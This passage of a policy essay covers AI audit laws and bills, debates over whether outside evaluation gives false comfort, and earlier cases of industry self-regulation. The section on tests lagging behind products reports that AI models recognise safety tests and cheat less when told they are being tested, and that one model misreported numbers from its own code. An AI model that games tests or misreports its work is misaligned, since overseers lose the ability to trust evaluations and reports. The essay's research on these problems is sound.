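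| EU Digital Services Act | How the largest platforms manage risks to the public and meet their other duties | A yearly independent auditor with access to data, premises and staff; approved researchers can request internal data | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | In force |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models that pose a systemic risk | The company and, under the voluntary Code, usually independent evaluators; the Commission can run its own evaluation and demand access to the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
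| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models and serious incidents | No outside checker required; large developers must disclose how far they used one | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | No outside audit required; a new state office receives reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
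| FRONTIER Act | Whether developers follow their frameworks and, for the largest, whether their precautions are adequate | A yearly auditor; for the largest, also a licensed verifier; both see unredacted records and can interview staff | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Bill in the House of Representatives |
| Anthropic's draft | Models and company practices that could cause a catastrophe | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Commerce can ask a federal court to block a model | Unintroduced draft; Anthropic has promised changes |

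The DSA has the strongest provision for outside researchers. A researcher who wants internal data applies to a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding and keep the data secure. The platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it found that the platform had obstructed researchers' access to public data. An AI company that closes an academic's account faces no comparable penalty under the American laws in the table.

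The AI Act itself requires developers of the riskiest models to test them. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, also requires signatories to use independent external evaluators. But a signatory can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception depends on what "qualified" means. The European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June, almost a year after the Code appeared, the office was still asking experts what qualifications and independence to require.

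California's law mainly requires disclosure. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises it for leaving companies free to choose their own safety measures. That freedom makes the law easier to obey, but it also leaves each company to judge whether its own measures work. The fines are small too. A company that saved $10 million by skipping tests would still be $9 million ahead after a single $1 million fine.

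### Two kinds of check in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would sort developers by size. A "large" developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

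Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to report whether they followed it. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. The audit would catch a company that broke its own rules, but it wouldn't assess whether those rules were any good.

Very large developers would therefore also need an independent verification organisation, or IVO, licensed by a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the precautions are good enough, including those for models that only the company's staff use. It would work roughly like this:

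1. The IVO inspects unredacted records and systems and interviews staff. Its report must describe any important limit on what it could see.
2. At least every six months, it sends its report to the government and the company at the same time.
3. The company has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that would be enough.
4. The company publishes the report with redactions, which it must justify. If an official objects that a redaction is too broad, the under secretary reviews it.
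5. If new evidence overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. If it finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it has 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model.

Sending the report to the company and the government at the same time prevents the company from softening it before the government sees it, which is an improvement on most voluntary arrangements. The licence also matters, because an IVO can lose it if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe.

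The bill is weaker on what happens after a bad report. It sets fines for a company that fails to answer the IVO, but leaves the rules on when the company must carry out a repair to later regulations. An unfavourable report doesn't stop a release. To suspend a model, the Secretary must find an "imminent" risk of catastrophe, so the burden of proof stays with the government. Hassabis's proposal would come closer to the drug amendments once its tests were compulsory.

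The bill's definition of adequate precautions also leaves a lot to judgment. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that believes its model will cure cancer could therefore defend a very large risk, and the IVO would have to decide how credible that belief is.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. An auditor can hardly reconstruct why a company ignored a warning if nobody wrote the decision down. The bill requires companies to keep audit reports and the material behind them, which helps only if that material was created.

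OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would also require outside evaluation, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

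Bullock's criticism is persuasive, though it also applies to part of the FRONTIER Act. The bill requires IVOs to be licensed, but not the auditors who check each year whether a company followed its own framework. Those auditors need only "demonstrated competence", and the company picks them.

The two bills differ most over who can stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend it first and defend the decision afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model. Hashim reports that the court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users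 and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

Anthropic has reason to worry about official power, because the government froze its best models overnight in June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse" but must also be usable when needed. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino and replies that courts can review a suspension later, but a loss of control over an AI may be impossible to undo. For catastrophic risks, Mowshowitz has the better argument. The FRONTIER Act already limits abuse by making a first order expire after 45 days and giving the developer a quick hearing.

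Both bills would also override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also names Illinois' SB 315, so federal audits would replace the yearly audits due there from 2028. In June, Anthropic (2026) had said states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Cimino conceded that the draft's wording on state laws needed work, and the company promised to revise it. A weak federal law could leave the public with less scrutiny than the states had already secured.

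### Whether governments can do the job

How well a legal duty works depends on the people who enforce it. The FRONTIER Act gives a new official 180 days to write three sets of rules and start building a licensing system for a profession that barely exists. Developers' fees would pay for the register of companies, but not for supervising IVOs.

Drug regulation suggests that money can solve part of this problem. In the late 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug. In 1992 Congress let the agency start charging companies for reviews. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers, who cut the typical review time roughly in half. But an agency that depends on companies' fees may grow too friendly with them.

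George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit, which economists call "capture". AI companies have plenty of opportunities to do this because they employ most of the experts and are helping to write the bills. Having several enforcers is a sensible protection. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general receive reports and sue, and the DSA lets researchers find problems that a regulator missed. These measures don't help much if the regulators, attorneys general and researchers all rely on the same captured auditors.

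### Delay

The best evidence that compulsory proof can be harmful comes from the drug amendments. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that American companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year before 1962 and about 16 a year afterwards. He concluded that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the amendments, and the FDA's review of older drugs suggests that many of the missing ones would not have worked. Still, regulators have a reason to be too slow, because deaths caused by a bad drug are easier to notice than deaths among patients waiting for a good one.

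Most of the AI laws avoid delays by letting companies release models without waiting for approval. Supporters of a legal duty accept weaker protection in exchange, since an auditor who visits every six months may arrive after the company has replaced the model.

Laws can also keep bad tests in use. Axios (2025) reported that Anthropic objected to rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting each IVO propose its own methods and revoking its licence if they become obsolete. Anthropic's draft is more rigid on this point because the Commerce Department couldn't improve the standards.

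### Compelled speech

American companies can also object that a law forcing them to publish safety reports violates their freedom of speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A count of failed tests probably qualifies as that kind of information, but a company's opinion about how dangerous its product is may not.

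A 2022 California law required companies to report on whether the design of their websites could expose children to harmful material. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about controversial speech. The court reached this conclusion even though the reports were to go to state officials rather than the public.

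An AI law could reduce the problem by requiring companies to provide records and leaving opinions to auditors. Requiring disclosures about stolen models and biological weapons would also be legally safer than requiring them about offensive speech. But the risk reports most informative to outsiders are full of the company's own judgments, and courts haven't settled how far a legislature can require companies to disclose those.

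### Small firms

The main laws exempt start-ups, so the worry that compulsory audits would crush them is fairly easy to answer. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, as saying it covers only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford a $600,000 audit.

The exemptions may be too generous. Safe Superintelligence has no products to sell, so it would probably fall below the $50 million revenue threshold and escape the yearly audit however much it spent. Outside estimates suggest that DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the bill's computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, even though better methods will let developers build equally dangerous models with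 less computing.

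## The case that outside evaluation gives false comfort

Requiring scrutiny helps only if the scrutiny is sound. Some critics, including people who have worked on AI safety for years, think a poor check can be worse than none, because people who would have been wary of an unchecked product may relax when they hear that experts have tested it.

The critics argue that the tests can't support the claims companies make, that passing a test gives companies permission they should have to seek from the public, and that audits teach organisations to produce paperwork.

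### Tests that lag behind the product

A safety test takes time to design and check, and the developer may have a new model by the time the test is ready. In July, just before an American deadline for new testing standards, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that models had become too capable for the benchmarks for hacking ability. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, a benchmark can't show how much more dangerous each one is than the last.

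Evaluators may soon have the harder task of measuring whether AI companies have slowed down. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and proposed that embedded evaluators confirm it. AI progress has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what they would measure. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that Amodei had an "extremely naive" idea of the work involved. Even embedded evaluators need a valid test, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title.

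Better tests would not remove every difficulty. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do. If testers fail to get a model to help design a virus, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have missed the right prompt, tool or extra training, which somebody else may find after release. Tests can therefore show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show it is harmless.

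Models have also become better at recognising tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice measured how much this can matter by giving two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

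| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the newer model's behaviour changed a great deal. That model had also misreported numbers from its own code so plausibly that peralice at first suspected a bug in the automatic graders.

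Suppose the maker of the chatbot for teenagers runs 30,000 test conversations without a failure, enough to support its claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. If the chatbot detects that 99% of them are tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 300 show how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1%, a hundred times higher than the company thinks.

Test results can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A false description of the purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one. This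 may explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

The OpenAI study weakens the claim that tests give false *comfort*. It doesn't let a company infer a real-world failure rate from a test score, since the test could overstate or understate that rate. Few outsiders could repeat the comparison, because companies hold the records of real use.

Predictable tests misled regulators long before chatbots. The University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes how Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory conditions and cut their pollution, then emitted up to 40 times the American limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the cheating by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The scandal is therefore a good reason to prevent products from detecting tests, but it does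 little to support the case against outside testing.

### Permission without a public decision

Even a perfect test wouldn't satisfy people who think that companies shouldn't be building the product. Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, object to the whole practice of evaluation for this reason. Their argument has three premises:

1. Evaluation makes sense only if the law stops companies from developing or deploying systems with dangerous capabilities. No such law exists, and evaluation draws effort away from passing one.
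2. Evaluation moves the burden of proof away from AI companies.
3. Evaluators are not independent of the companies, despite claiming to be.

They conclude that evaluation does harm, should receive no further investment and perhaps should stop.

Leading AI researchers warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree widely about how likely that is and how to prevent it. The campaigners think that when experts reasonably disagree about whether a research programme could kill everyone, the burden of proof should be on the people running it to show that it won't. Evaluators assume the opposite, that a company may carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

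The strongest part of the case is that even an accurate evaluation can lead people to neglect questions it doesn't answer. An evaluator might truthfully tell a minister that a model can't yet help anyone build a weapon, and the minister might then turn to other business even though the next model is due in four months. The same can happen with smaller risks. A school board may ask only whether a chatbot passed its test when it ought to decide whether it wants pupils confiding in one.

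The premise about the law was stronger a few years ago. Evaluators themselves saw the need for legal backing. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* assumes that regulations will require independent audits, and action when the results are worrying. Europe now has some of that backing, since the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the Commission has to justify such a step, whereas the campaigners want the burden of proof to fall on the developer.

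Whether evaluation draws effort away from legislation is much harder to judge. Legislators may find it easier to require tests that somebody already knows how to run. American drug law offers some support for this, because Congress built the strong 1962 law on the weak 1938 one. But the weak law lasted 24 years, so campaigners could reasonably cite the same history to show how long a half-measure can delay a better law.

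### Paperwork in place of safety

Auditing can also change the organisations that undergo it. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, argues that political demands for accountability caused auditing to expand greatly, and that people expected more from audits than auditors could deliver. Auditors can't watch every operation in a hospital, so they check whether the hospital has a system for monitoring operations. The hospital then has a reason to build a system that is easy to audit, whether or not it makes patients safer.

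Power describes two ways that audits go wrong. In "decoupling", one department satisfies the auditors while everyone else works as before. In "colonisation", the audit's priorities take over, and staff concentrate on what they can document. An AI company's safety team might write excellent reports that nobody consults before a release, or it might spend its time on harms that are easy to tabulate.

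The loss of a British military aircraft shows that good paperwork can be dangerous. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression.

The Nimrod had a recent "safety case", a document that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe, much as an AI company's risk report does. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, says that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence team, and that another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, remained open or poorly controlled. Officials signed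 off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base had played no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

This failure did not require anyone to lie. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that people assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not prevent the failure either. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the inquiry blamed QinetiQ along with BAE Systems and the ministry.

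Other industries have had similar trouble. A witness told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground. Allford notes in *The process safety audit* that critics also faulted auditing after the Texas City refinery explosion and the Buncefield fuel depot fire, both in 2005.

An AI audit could fail in the same way if the auditor accepts the company's description of how people use the product. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a method for limiting safety claims to what the tests support, and warns that the method could become "compliance theatre" if the developer alone defines real use. An auditor could then confirm every number in the claim about the teenagers' chatbot without looking at any conversation longer than 50 messages.

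Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when done properly and wanted to keep them. He recommended making them shorter, writing them with the front-line staff who operate and maintain the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also advised bringing the work in-house, meaning that the armed forces and their regulator would do it instead of the manufacturer, so his advice doesn't favour self-regulation. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be a safety case written with the schools and families who use it.

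Evidence from hospitals is mixed. *Do audits work to improve hospital care* summarises a review which found that audits imposed from outside raise awareness but have little lasting effect, while audits that staff initiate are more likely to change practice. The review also found that audit data help staff raise problems with their managers. A safety engineer who has lost an argument about a release date could use an auditor's report in the same way.

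### What the replies answer

Careful evaluators don't claim to show that a model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its goal is not to designate any system as "safe". The head of METR said in an interview that she wouldn't describe its work up to then as meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements limited whom it could warn. These statements rebut the charge that evaluators overstate what their tests can measure. The objection about permission remains, because a company can still name METR in a system card, and readers may remember the name better than the caveat. The statements even help the campaigners, because companies can't cite an evaluation as proof that a model is safe if evaluators can't establish that.

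The best practical reply is that outside testers, including the British and American government institutes, find faults and companies fix them. In 2025, for example, the American centre showed that an attacker could take control of the computer ChatGPT's agent was using, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. Such cases count against the claim that outside checks produce only paperwork. Even an imperfect test can be useful, because one clear failure is enough to show that something is wrong. But fixing a fault doesn't show how many others remain, or settle whether the company should be building the product at all.

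In another reply, Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* argues that the usual alternatives to evaluation are guesswork and self-regulation, and that even a bad evaluation provides some information, especially to people who understand what it measured. But it can mislead people who don't. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a test passes every safe model and 60% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes still has about a 6% chance of being dangerous. A government that accepts a risk of at most 5% should refuse the model with or without the test. If officials hear only that independent experts passed the model and let it through, the test has made things worse.

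In most places, though, no government decides whether to release a model. A company that would otherwise have released all its models does less harm if it holds back the 40% of dangerous ones that fail the test. So Manheim's reply is convincing about release decisions but less so about legislation, because legislators could conclude from the same test results that they needn't act.

Campaigners for a pause have an alternative to testing models. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved training run. They would check a simpler claim than "this model is safe", and governments would already have decided what to allow. But this is also external scrutiny, and it would need honest inspectors with access to companies' computing records, so people who reject today's evaluations may still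 need some of the same institutions.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Each complaint makes predictions that researchers could check:

| Complaint | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests lag behind products | Products often fail in use at rates that recent tests of the same version had seemed to rule out | Test results predict failure rates in use for one model after another |
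| A pass gives undeserved permission | Favourable evaluations make officials less willing to regulate, even when the reports state their limits | Officials use evaluators' findings to stop a release or pass a stronger law |
| Paperwork replaces safety | Audited companies produce more documents but have as many serious incidents as similar unaudited ones | Audits lead companies to change products or delay releases, and serious incidents fall |

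Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use. If the company publishes the results, they could provide evidence on the first row. The incident comparison will be difficult, because there are few frontier companies and an auditor may uncover incidents that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The effect on officials would be easier to study. Researchers could give legislative staff the same description of a model, show a random half of them a favourable evaluation with all its caveats, and ask both groups whether the model's developer should need a licence.

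## How self-regulation worked out in earlier industries

People who want outsiders to check AI companies often appeal to history. Brundage and colleagues, for example, write that companies "grading their own homework" have a "checkered track record in many industries". American nuclear operators and game publishers are counterexamples to the blunter claim that companies abandon their own rules as soon as the rules cost them money. But few industries have had their advantages, and geneticists, chemical manufacturers, websites, advertisers and Meta all policed themselves with less help.

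### Asilomar and the DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They often grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some worried about accidentally creating a new disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off the most dangerous experiments. The request had no legal force, but *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that researchers observed the pause even though they were eager to get back to work.

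In February 1975, 133 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers, to decide how recombinant DNA research could safely resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. These ranged from wearing lab coats and not eating in the laboratory to working behind air locks and showering before leaving. A few experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins, had to wait for better safeguards. Scientists would follow these rules voluntarily until national bodies wrote official ones.

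In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar rules. At first, the guidelines bound only NIH-funded research (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Other federal agencies then adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies chose to comply.

In Peterson's account, the NIH was an awkward regulator because it had too few staff to monitor laboratories and relied on committees at the universities where the scientists worked. It also had a conflict of interest, because it funded the research it was supposed to restrain. Many scientists thought the first complete draft of the guidelines was weaker than what they had agreed at Asilomar. The NIH's advisers tightened the draft after 48 biologists signed a letter of protest.

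At the time of Asilomar, nobody had found a practical use for recombinant DNA. By 1977 it looked as though bacteria could be made to produce human insulin, and rival teams in California and Massachusetts were trying to copy the insulin gene. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists at the University of California had admitted breaking the rules by putting a rat's insulin gene into bacteria not certified for such work. The experiment created no hazard, but other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly while a Harvard team was taking much longer with similar experiments.

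The NIH could punish a scientist by withholding grants. In 1980 a researcher at UCLA used recombinant genes on patients in Israel and Italy without permission from his university or the NIH. According to the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), the government withheld $162,283 of funding. A company that paid for its own research had no grant to lose, but it needed to sell its products. So the government had the FDA announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the NIH guidelines.

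Congress considered stricter controls, including licences for laboratories, but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Meanwhile, scientists who reviewed the experiments concluded that the worst fears had been exaggerated. The NIH relaxed the guidelines several times, and in 1981 it exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, proposed with a colleague that the guidelines become entirely voluntary. The NIH's advisers instead voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions that took its money.

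Peterson reports that the experiments went ahead without any material escaping from a laboratory. This good record can't show that the rules prevented a disaster, because the organisms people feared may never have been possible. *Taking responsibility* (2025), an essay in *Science*, argues that this kind of self-government by scientists may win the public's acquiescence for a while but eventually breeds distrust. The organisers of Asilomar had limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and whether anyone should do the research at all.

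### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices for preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and dealing with people living near chemical plants.

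The codes said little about results. A member had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but could decide how much to reduce. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association didn't require an outside check. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

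King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because federal law had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Around 130 of these companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because some are much more dangerous than others. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then worked out how much a factory of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally release, and scored each factory by the difference between that figure and what it actually released.

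Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the programme. In the main analysis, members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

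Responsible Care's members improved no faster than they had before the programme began, while companies outside it sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have contributed to that faster improvement by drawing attention to the companies outside it. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so without a comparison between members and non-members, the programme would have looked like a success, and the association could truthfully have advertised cleaner factories.

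Safety involves accidents as well as routine pollution. In 2013 the economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership cut a plant's yearly risk of an accident by about two-thirds. Both findings could be right, because a company has more reason to follow voluntary advice about explosions, which hurt the company itself, than about slow pollution, which mostly harms the neighbours.

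The industry later made Responsible Care stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party checks. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. Outsiders could do that research only because the law already required companies to publish the data.

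### Online privacy, 1998 to 2000

In the 1990s, American websites began collecting personal information from visitors, and the FTC encouraged the industry to write its own privacy rules. The FTC judged those rules by four principles that governments had developed since 1973. A website should tell people what it collects (notice), let them refuse further uses of it (choice), let them see and correct it (access), and protect it from misuse (security).

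In March 1998, 40 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff spent two weeks checking more than 1,400 websites for privacy notices. The FTC concluded that voluntary efforts had "fallen short of what is needed to protect consumers". It repeated the survey in February and March 2000, this time examining what the notices said.

| | 1998 survey | 2000 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 674 commercial sites | 335 sites chosen at random from the busiest |
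| Collected personal information | 92% | 97% |
| Posted any privacy notice | 14% | 88% |
| Fuller protection | 2% had a comprehensive policy | 20% covered all four principles, at least in part |
| Most popular sites that posted any notice | 71% of 111 | 100% of 91 |

The rise from 14% to 88% exaggerates the improvement, because the second sample came from busier sites. The last row is a fairer comparison. Even among the most popular sites, only 42% covered all four principles in 2000. Websites were much more likely to post a notice than to take the harder step of giving people control over their data.

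The surveys measured what websites promised, so a site could pass even if it broke its own privacy policy by selling users' data. The FTC could act against a company for breaking its privacy policy but generally couldn't require it to adopt one. As with safety claims, this gave companies a legal reason to promise little.

In a 1998 report, the FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy online, after finding that 89% of the children's sites it surveyed collected information from children. Congress passed one four months later. The agency gave the industry more time to protect adults' privacy through self-regulation, and a majority of the commissioners did so again in 1999. In *Privacy Online* (2000), the FTC asked Congress, by three votes to two, to require commercial websites to follow all four of its privacy principles, partly because only 8% of sites in a random sample displayed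 a seal from a private privacy programme.

In his dissent attached to *Fair Information Practices in the Electronic Marketplace* (2000), Orson Swindle objected that no numbers could ever be high enough to satisfy the majority. He had a point, because the FTC had asked for "broad-based and effective" self-regulation without saying what percentage would count, so the industry couldn't know when it had done enough. But it's hard to think of a reasonable threshold that 20% would have met.

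Congress did not pass the law for adults. The next year the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, promised "a strong, pro-privacy agenda" in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, which meant more enforcement of existing law. The agency's summary of the agenda quotes him as saying that it was "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write workable legislation.

### Do Not Track

Ten years later, the industry got another chance with Do Not Track, a browser setting that sent a signal with every page request, asking the site and its advertisers not to track the user across the internet. FTC staff endorsed the idea in December 2010, and Firefox offered the setting a few months later. In February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented companies that delivered most of the targeted advertising on the American web, promised at a White House event that its members would begin to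 honour such a signal.

The promise was vague because nobody had agreed on what "tracking" meant. Privacy groups thought an advertiser receiving the signal should stop collecting data about the user. Many advertisers thought they only had to stop showing targeted advertisements and could keep collecting data for purposes such as market research. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards for the web, set up a working group to settle the question. Even with a clear definition, users would have had no practical way to check whether an advertiser had obeyed.

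Commercial pressure then broke the agreement. Advertisers stood to lose little if only a few privacy enthusiasts switched the signal on. But in mid-2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would turn on Do Not Track by default, which could have removed a large share of the public from targeted advertising. The alliance said that its members needn't honour a signal that the user hadn't chosen. The objection was reasonable, but the advertisers didn't honour the signals that people had chosen either. The alliance left the working group in 2013, and the consortium closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard.

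A later browser signal, the Global Privacy Control, shows what legal backing can add. California law treats it as a binding request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, including that it had ignored the signal. The newer signal covers less than the earlier one, and some websites still ignore it, but Californians whose requests are ignored can complain to an official who has the power to act.

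### Meta and teenagers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told the public that it took young people's safety seriously and studied the effects of its products, but it made no single promise comparable to the Asilomar rules. Outsiders had to rely on Meta's account of what the studies found.

In March 2021, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that research showed using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Two senators asked Facebook for its internal research in August, and the company replied without providing the studies.

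The Wall Street Journal published some of the findings a month later, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. In another study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram.

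Meta answered that the newspaper had picked out the worst results. The survey had asked teenagers about 12 problems, such as loneliness, anxiety and sadness. For every problem except body image, girls who had it were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. The company was also right that these surveys couldn't establish cause and effect, because they recorded what teenagers believed about the app.

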